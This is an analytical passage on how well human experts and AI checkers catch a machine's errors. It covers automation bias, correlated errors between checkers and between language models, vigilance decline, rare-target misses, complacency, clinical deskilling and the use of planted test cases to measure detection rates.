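The bias can remain substantial after general education about AI. Ashoo describes a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received error-prone answers from a language model were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but if every physician in the trial had received it, the trial cannot show whether the bias would have been larger without it.

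There is better evidence for giving people more specific information. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about where an AI system tends to fail, such as that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They asked 225 people recruited online to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and saw its true accuracy whenever an item belonged to a type that the AI handled much less accurately.

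The descriptions could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's errors on the types of cases that came with a warning and relied on it more for everything else. In the formula above, a description gives the person a better estimate of m for the case at hand. Whether the descriptions helped depended on how obvious the AI's errors already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI's was probably wrong, which is hard if, for example, they can't tell two similar birds apart themselves.

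Vague warnings seem less effective. Participants in the heart-sound experiment knew that the AI was more likely to call a normal heart abnormal than to miss a murmur, and most of its errors in the first three blocks were false alarms. To be more useful, a hospital's warning would probably have to name the type of case, such as thin bleeds in images from a particular scanner. It would also have to be brief and rare to avoid alert fatigue. Warnings work only for failures that someone has already found, so they would not protect against a new malfunction or a deliberate attack.

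### Which errors experts can see

An expert is more likely to notice a machine's error when it conflicts with evidence the machine did not use. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County could conflict with such evidence. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little more than the recording and the patient's age and sex. When they disagreed with the AI, they could replay the recording but could not examine the patient or order a heart scan.

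A trial in a children's emergency department shows that the same doctors can be good at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which its researchers posted as a preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either staff assembled from templates or a language model drafted for a doctor to check. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 with AI drafts.

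Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which suggests that they were reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations (27%) it had expanded wrongly. This was a small trial at one hospital, but the difference between the two rates is large. None of the errors in the final medical records was rated as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

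To catch an error, an expert needs a reason to check the output as well as the evidence to correct it. An unsupported statement, such as a symptom the child never had, can clash with what the doctor remembers. But a wrongly expanded abbreviation may read well. The doctor probably had the evidence to correct it, since the original abbreviation was in the notes, but nothing in the sentence gave them a reason to look.

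The table sets these results beside those of the other experiments. The measures differ, so the percentages allow only a rough comparison.

| Machine's error | What the expert could compare it with | Errors rejected or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement in a discharge summary | Medical record and memory of the visit | 82% |
| Wrong diagnosis from an electrocardiogram | The tracing and usually the patient | About 75% |
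| Wrong heart-sound classification, last block | The same recording | 58% |
| Deliberately harmful treatment advice | The written case | About 51% |
| Wrong mammogram score, very experienced radiologists | The same image | 46% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | The original notes | 27% |
| Wrong mammogram score, inexperienced radiologists | The same image | 20% |

Outside evidence explains part of this pattern. Skill explains some of the rest, since very experienced radiologists rejected more than twice as many wrong scores as inexperienced ones when reading the same images. But the nurse experiment suggests that skill alone is not enough, because its participants could judge many of the cases correctly until they saw a misleading prediction.

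*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Ashoo divides verifying a language model's medical answer into three steps. The physician checks that the cited sources exist and contain the information attributed to them, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step may take a minute, but the last can require the physician to work out the whole answer independently, which removes much of the reason for using the model.

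Few clinicians are likely to do that for every answer. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated and the model is now old, but newer models may make the task harder if their remaining errors are more plausible.

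Hospitals can make some errors easier to see by changing what appears on the screen. Software that drafts a discharge summary could show each original abbreviation beside its expansion, and a mammography viewer could place the previous scan next to the new one. But if the expert and the machine have only the same image and the same feature misleads both, a better display will not help. The hospital then needs a check by a person or system that makes different mistakes.

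## Whether checkers make the same mistakes

If an expert and a checker are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). Organisations that add a second check often count on a gain of this size. The gain is smaller if whatever misleads the expert, such as a blurred image, also tends to mislead the checker.

How much less depends on r, the correlation between the two parties' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both parties are always wrong on the same cases. If p and q are their error rates, then:

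P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table applies the formula to two parties who are each wrong 5% of the time.

| r | Cases both get wrong | Share of the decider's errors that the checker also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At r = 0.3, nearly seven times as many errors get past both parties as multiplying their error rates would predict. The checker is still right in 95% of all cases, but the detection rate for the decider's errors (d in the residual-error formula) falls from 95% to about 67%.

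### Dependence levels in nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often a second action fails after the first has failed. Many use equations from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published in draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. An analyst first estimates the checker's basic failure rate, N, as if nobody else had made a mistake, then picks one of five levels of dependence.

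| Level of dependence | Chance that the checker fails after the first person has failed | If N = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that the THERP equations are all one equation with different weights. If the first person has failed, the checker's chance of failing is a + (1 − a)N, where N is the checker's usual error rate and a is the degree of dependence. The value of a is 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. When both people have the same error rate, a equals r, the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence.

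The equation shows why hiring a better checker may achieve little. At low dependence, halving N from 1% to 0.5% lowers the checker's failure rate after a colleague's error from about 6% to only 5.5%. With N at 1%, reducing dependence from moderate to low lowers that rate from about 15% to 6%.

Analysts choose a level by considering how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. The weights rest almost entirely on expert judgment, and Yang and Park report that they had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model that examines how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

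Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. In their eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, always above the moderate level. These estimates are probably too high. Students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials, but Yang and Park assumed that without dependence students would fail the second only 0.1% of the time, so nearly every joint failure counted as dependence. Each estimate also relies on only one or two joint failures. The same operator performed both actions, so the experiment did not test one person checking another.

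### When both checkers have the same information

Two people can make mistakes on the same cases without influencing each other. Suppose a tenth of scans are hard to read, and two radiologists in separate rooms each misread 30% of the hard scans and 1% of the easy ones. Within each group of scans, their errors are unrelated. But over all scans, each radiologist is wrong 3.9% of the time and both are wrong about 0.9% of the time, six times as often as if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.2, and hiding one radiologist's answer from the other would not lower it.

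Sharing a machine can lead checkers to make the same mistakes, as a hard scan can. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments. Half had an automated aid that announced most events but failed to announce six. These students missed an average of 2.4 of the six, while those without the aid missed 0.2. Both groups had the same gauges and map, which were always accurate, so the aided students' misses came mostly from relying on the aid. A partner who relied on the same aid would tend to miss the same events.

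*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether having a partner helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid again missed six events, and it also gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did not differ significantly from individuals. If each person misses 31% of the events and partners' errors are unrelated, a pair should miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six.

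A trained second pilot might help more than Skitka's co-pilots did. They were students who had multiplication problems to solve at the same time, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Each student also knew that someone else was watching and may have made less effort as a result, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reduced effort from that of the shared aid.

Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen helped significantly. Students who had learned about the two kinds of automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many events. Training may therefore help a crew question a shared machine's instructions but do little to help them notice events it fails to report.

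### When the checker sees the first answer

Children's hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. They called a check "primed" if one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as a dose she had just calculated.

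Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but 92.5% of these doses received a primed check and only 1% (36 doses) received an independent one. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may not have reduced errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

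These results are evidence against primed checks, but the evidence is limited because only 231 doses in this group had an incomplete check or none. They provide almost no evidence about independent checks, of which there were only 36.

Double-checking looked more effective when it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy left the decision to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a specific doubt, which would have given their colleague something to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

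*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised, and their quality varied considerably. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are lacking but still supports judicious use of independent checks. This position is reasonable, but nurses in the children's hospital hardly ever performed checks that were independent.

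A documented double-check is not necessarily an independent one, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff completed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double-check. To make a check independent, a hospital could have the second nurse work out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's result, but a ward short of nurses may not manage this for every dose.

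### Less effort because someone else is checking

People may also work less hard if they know that someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those with a partner checked the system less often and found 25% fewer of its failures than those working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs did no better than one person.

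Even if people put in less effort when they have a partner, a pair would usually still find more failures than one person working alone. If each person finds 60% of failures alone but 25% fewer (45%) with a partner, two people with unrelated errors would together find about 70%. The partners in the experiment probably also tended to miss the same failures, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage from working in pairs.

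Participants who expected individual feedback on their performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than one person. For a hospital, this suggests recording what each checker found as well as the joint result.

Later experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) help separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of seeing the partner's answer. Participants searched images that resembled mammograms for a hidden letter E. In the first experiment, the members of each pair inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks, and they searched as thoroughly as people working alone. Together they found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for one person. If the partners' errors were unrelated, their individual detection rates would give a combined rate of about 73%,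 so r was close to zero.

Real mammograms are unlikely to give such a low correlation. Several participants found each letter, so most misses were probably lapses of attention, which happen to different people at different times. A faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, so different readers are more likely to miss the same one.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for three-quarters of the session and then to miss every letter. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9). But once the marks stopped, they found about as many letters as people working alone (34% versus 36%) and raised fewer false alarms.

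In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks, and seeing a partner's answers did more harm. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and missed more defects. Cymek suspects the heavier workload explains the difference. If so, seeing a colleague's answer is riskier for a nurse with six other patients than for a radiologist who can concentrate on one scan.

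### Language models that share mistakes

Using one language model to check another avoids social loafing in the human sense, but the two may have learned the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It used two large sets of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and a smaller set in which 20 models assessed résumés.

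Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A hospital therefore cannot assume that models from different suppliers will make different mistakes.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. This may be because they make few simple errors, so most of their remaining errors are on questions where a wrong answer looks plausible. Whatever the cause, replacing both the decider and the monitor with more accurate models may reduce the total number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

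This agreement rate measures something different from r, which shows only how often both models are wrong together. If a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and the disagreement may prompt someone to look again. If two models are both wrong in 1.7% of cases and choose at random among three wrong answers, they will agree on a wrong answer in about 0.6% of all cases. If they choose the same answer 87% of the time when both are wrong, the figure rises to about 1.5%.

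The 87% figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. It is how often models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. If errors were unrelated, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

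At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine-tenths of those the majority got wrong. Voting could not identify the correct model in those cases, but a lawyer could review any question on which the models disagreed. Many of these reviews would be false alarms, since one weak model among 15 will often dissent from a correct majority.

Earlier language models also shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 of them all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. Each question had ten options, and on one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 160 questions, in which case the models were right.

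*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) applies the concern to models that judge other models' answers. A judge that shares the other model's misconception will approve the error, even if it follows its instructions carefully. Giving the judge the text of the relevant statute or drug label would probably help more than adding another judge, because the text does not depend on what the models learned in training.

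### How far experts' and machines' errors overlap

An expert and a machine should share fewer mistakes than two machines do, because they learn from different experience and often have different information. Zöller and colleagues' results fit this, since a physician and a language model shared a wrong first diagnosis less often than two models did. In Warren and colleagues' study, a human reader and an AI flagged extra cancers before arbitration, but this is weaker support because an AI that flags more women will catch more cancers even if its errors overlap with the reader's.

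Some of this advantage disappears if the expert works from the machine's output. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects it found. The marks covered about 95% of the defects but omitted five near the end.

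Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate rose from 16% to 34%. In Yang and Park's equation, this corresponds to a dependence of about 21%, between the moderate and high levels. Both groups took their time and inspected almost all of every board, so a supervisor tracking only inspection time would have noticed nothing wrong. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept scanning the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

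The overlap could be larger in a real factory or hospital. The researchers chose which defects the robot would miss, and people working alone found most of them easily. A real machine is more likely to miss faint defects, which people also find difficult, so people would miss more of them both because they are hard to see and because they are paying less attention.

### How an organisation can measure the overlap

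A hospital can estimate r from its own records if it has two judgments on each case, made separately, and later learns the right answer. It then counts how often each party was wrong and how often both were. The table shows invented results for 2,000 scans.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 1,834 | 66 | 1,900 |
| Radiologist wrong | 66 | 34 | 100 |
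| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

Both were wrong on 34 scans, or 1.7%, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about five such scans. Rearranging the correlation formula gives:

r = [P(both wrong) − pq] / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = (0.017 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.3

Even with 2,000 scans, the estimate is imprecise. Chance variation in the number of joint errors alone would make any value from about 0.2 to 0.45 plausible. A small clinic would need to pool its records with other clinics.

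The most serious mistake would be to investigate only the cases on which the two disagreed. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so the hospital would find none of the 34 joint errors and would conclude that the software was an almost perfectly independent check. The hospital also has to follow up a random sample of agreements, or wait for outcomes such as interval cancers.

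Unequal error rates can also make r misleading. If the radiologist misreads 5% of scans and the software 20%, r cannot exceed about 0.46, even if the software misreads every scan that the radiologist does. An r of 0.4 would then mean that the software also misreads nearly all of the scans that the radiologist does. Reporting the share of the radiologist's misread scans that the software also gets wrong avoids this problem and is easier for staff to understand.

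Planted errors can provide an answer sooner. Yang and Park's formula estimates dependence from w, the number of errors that the first checker missed, and m, the number of those that the second checker missed too:

a = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

In a simulated pharmacy, for example, the first checker might miss 40 planted errors and the second might miss 14 of those 40. If the second checker misses 20% of errors when working alone, unrelated failures would account for eight of the 14, and a is about 19%. The hospital has to measure that 20% rate on similar errors, because too low a rate exaggerates the dependence, as it probably did for the student reactor operators. Planted errors also need to resemble the mistakes staff really make, or the result will not apply to the ward.

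To find out why checkers fail together, a hospital can hide the first checker's answer from the second in a randomly chosen half of cases. If the dependence between their errors falls sharply in that half, seeing the answer was the main problem, and the hospital can change the screen or the procedure. If the dependence hardly changes, the hospital should examine the cases both checkers got wrong. If these cluster in one type of image, both checkers may need better images, or a third party may need to examine those patients in another way. The hospital should repeat the measurement whenever the supplier updates the software, because the new version may fail on different cases.

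## Whether attention and skill last

A radiologist who begins checking a new AI system has usually read scans alone for years and expects the software to make mistakes. Three years later, the same radiologist may have approved tens of thousands of its answers, found few serious errors and rarely read a scan unaided. The radiologist's checks could then be weaker because attention drops during a shift, people overlook rare errors, consistent performance by the machine makes them complacent, and unused skills fade.

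### Attention drops within half an hour

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and asked volunteers to report its occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, says that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

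As a watch goes on, observers miss more signals and also raise fewer false alarms. In many experiments, they mainly become more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rarely one appears. Their ability to tell signals from background seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast pace.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments from medical screening by how long the signal lasts. Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to an anaesthetist watching a patient's vital signs than to a radiologist reading images.

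### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more targets in still images when the targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made the effect widely known. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, and they missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

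One explanation for the prevalence effect is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Some misses are also slips, where a person presses "absent" out of habit and notices the mistake at once. In easy searches, letting people correct their last answer removes many of these misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that this correction does not help in harder searches, and that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the prevalence effect.

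Targets in real screening are rarer than in most experiments. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

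Someone who monitors a machine is searching for the machine's errors, so each improvement in the machine makes the target rarer.

### Steady performance and complacency

People become complacent when a machine behaves the same way for so long that they check it less. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this complacency makes people miss failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail.

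Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected the malfunctions it detected. If it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct it. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The system detected 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next.

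Participants whose system alternated soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant system detected far fewer, and the gap grew over the sessions. In the last 20 minutes, the system stopped detecting anything. Participants who had worked with a constant system then improved, but they still detected fewer malfunctions than the others.

The experiment only partly supports the idea that better machines make people worse monitors. Participants whose system's accuracy stayed at 56% did no better at monitoring than those whose system stayed at 87.5%, although they had seen many more failures. Within that range, monitoring depended on whether accuracy was constant rather than how high it was. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also be a problem with systems that are right more than 99% of the time, but they did not test one.

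Workload also mattered. Participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very well, whether or not the system's reliability varied. A radiologist with only one queue to read may therefore be less at risk than a nurse who checks an infusion pump between other tasks. Experience seems to offer little protection. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in both experts and novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

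### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper about industrial control rooms, set out the problem of fading skill. Its argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over if it fails. But taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing a failure requires knowledge of the process. Operators develop both by doing the work that the machine now does.

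Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move an industrial process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process settled quickly, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting in both directions. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, a once-experienced operator may perform like a beginner after years of watching. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She concludes that automation can increase the need for training.

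The first operators of an automated plant learned their skills before it was automated, and their successors may never learn them. Similarly, a hospital could have radiologists who check its AI system well for a decade, then lose that ability as the older ones retire, even if the software and the rules stay the same.

### When a better machine has a weaker monitor

Improving a machine can bring no benefit if the monitor's detection rate falls far enough. If we ignore false alarms and assume that people act on every objection, the residual-error formula reduces to e(1 − d), where e is the machine's error rate and d is the monitor's detection rate. Halving e leaves the residual error unchanged if the share of errors the monitor misses doubles, which happens when the detection rate falls from d to 2d − 1. The table shows an invented case of 10,000 decisions.

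| | Machine's errors | Share the monitor detects | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Better machine, same monitor | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Better machine, weaker monitor | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Better machine, much weaker monitor | 100 | 30% | 70 |

The higher a monitor's initial detection rate, the smaller the drop that cancels the gain from a better machine. If the rate starts at 90%, a fall to 80% is enough. If it starts at 50%, the gain disappears only if the monitor stops detecting anything.

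Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause such a large fall, so complacency or lost skill would have to contribute. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate roughly quadrupled, but targets became 50 times rarer, so total misses fell from about 350 per 10,000 images to 30. If the increase was spread evenly, the miss rate rose about 30% each time the number of targets halved, well short of doubling.

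A decline in the monitor's detection rate matters most if the machine suddenly gets worse. Suppose a faulty update raises the machine's errors to 1,000 per 10,000 decisions. Until someone noticed the fault, a monitor who still detected 70% of errors would miss 300 of them, while one who had slipped to 40% would miss 600. Years of good machine performance could therefore weaken the human check that a hospital keeps to guard against such faults.

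### The Polish endoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from days without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

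The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors appear to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

This was an observational study, and Budzyń and colleagues list several other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have worked faster and seen different kinds of patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could have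 happened if those rates had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The results from the days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have stayed near the old level or risen. A change in patients or pace would produce a fall on both kinds of day, although the fall could also mean that doctors had become less careful generally.

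Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may simply have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI's help, which is closer to complacency. The researchers also suggest reduced motivation and focus. The distinction matters to a hospital because practice can restore a lost skill, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need a different remedy.

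A study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls its findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. Neither study settles the question. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such trials would separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in patients and workload.

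### Planted test cases

Airports already use one remedy for rare targets, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare.

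The benefit did not extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When students looked for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of the two letters, the students became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because planted displays drew students' eyes towards shapes like the planted target, without making them inspect more of each image. A hospital that planted only large bleeds might therefore make radiologists no better at noticing thin ones.

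Planted cases can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe compared them with double reading in two laboratory experiments with simulated images. With planted cases, each image had one initial reader instead of two, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at telling images with a target from those without one than under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

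About four in ten of their images were planted, far more than a working hospital could manage. Bursts of common targets are less of a burden. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only these bursts, with feedback, improved detection of rare targets. They also increased false alarms, and Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

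### Measuring the monitor with planted cases

Planted cases are useful even if they don't improve detection, because they let a hospital measure it. The hospital knows the right answer to each one, so it can estimate the detection rate, d, by dividing the number caught by the number planted. If radiologists catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 80%, plus or minus roughly 8 percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 planted cases in each period. A department could manage this, but collecting that many cases for one radiologist would take a long time.

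The hospital can then estimate how many real errors radiologists miss. If they caught 40 last year and their detection rate is 80%, the software made about 50 errors and they missed about ten.

This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and they may well be easier. People who design test cases tend to choose errors they can recognise, and an inserted tumour may have an unnaturally sharp edge. If radiologists catch 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the software made 80 errors last year and they missed 40 of them, four times the estimate. One way to reduce the problem is to plant errors that the software really made, including those discovered only when a patient returned.

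Planted cases also make errors more common, so radiologists may catch a larger share of them during a month of testing than in the months between tests. A department that wants to know its usual detection rate should therefore plant cases at the same low rate all year. It also has to mark them securely so that no invented result ends up in a patient's record.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches improved performance, which is the main argument for rotating staff. Since at least half of the usual decline comes in the first 15 minutes, a 30-minute limit would come too late to prevent much of it. Very short watches also cause problems, because each handover takes time and the new monitor may not know what has just happened.

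A break can restore alertness, but people return still expecting errors to be rare. Rotating staff therefore works well against tiredness but probably does little to reduce the prevalence effect. It may also reduce complacency if staff alternate between checking the machine and doing the work themselves.

Training can sometimes make long watches easier. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became almost automatic, and then showed no decline in performance during a session. This kind of training suits a fixed signal, such as a warning tone, but is less promising for detecting a machine's errors, which can take many forms.

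### Regular work without the machine

If skill fades through disuse, the obvious remedy is to have experts do some of the work unaided. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a very short version of this in a 1992 report. Twenty-four young adults repeatedly did simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. Their manual performance showed no lasting decline after the automated periods. Ten minutes is too short to expect a loss of skill, however, and the researchers said that longer periods of automation still needed testing.

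The Polish study is less encouraging. The software switched off on randomly chosen days, so doctors performed 47% of the examinations in the second period without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But other changes may have caused the fall, in which case the study does not show whether unaided work protects skill.

Patients also get worse care from unaided work if experts do better with the machine. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists record their own answers on some scans before seeing the software's results. They would still practise reading scans, but they would know that help was coming. In a simulator, staff can practise without expecting help. They can also practise taking over after a failure, which may be too rare or too dangerous to practise on patients.

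### Feedback and the choice of cases

Feedback improved performance in Mackworth's experiments, but its value depends on what people learn from it. A radiologist told each evening that all 300 of the day's approvals were correct learns mainly that errors are rare. Reports of errors the radiologist missed would be more useful, although in breast screening they can take two years to arrive. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues found signs that planted cases help by making targets seem more common, and not only by providing feedback.

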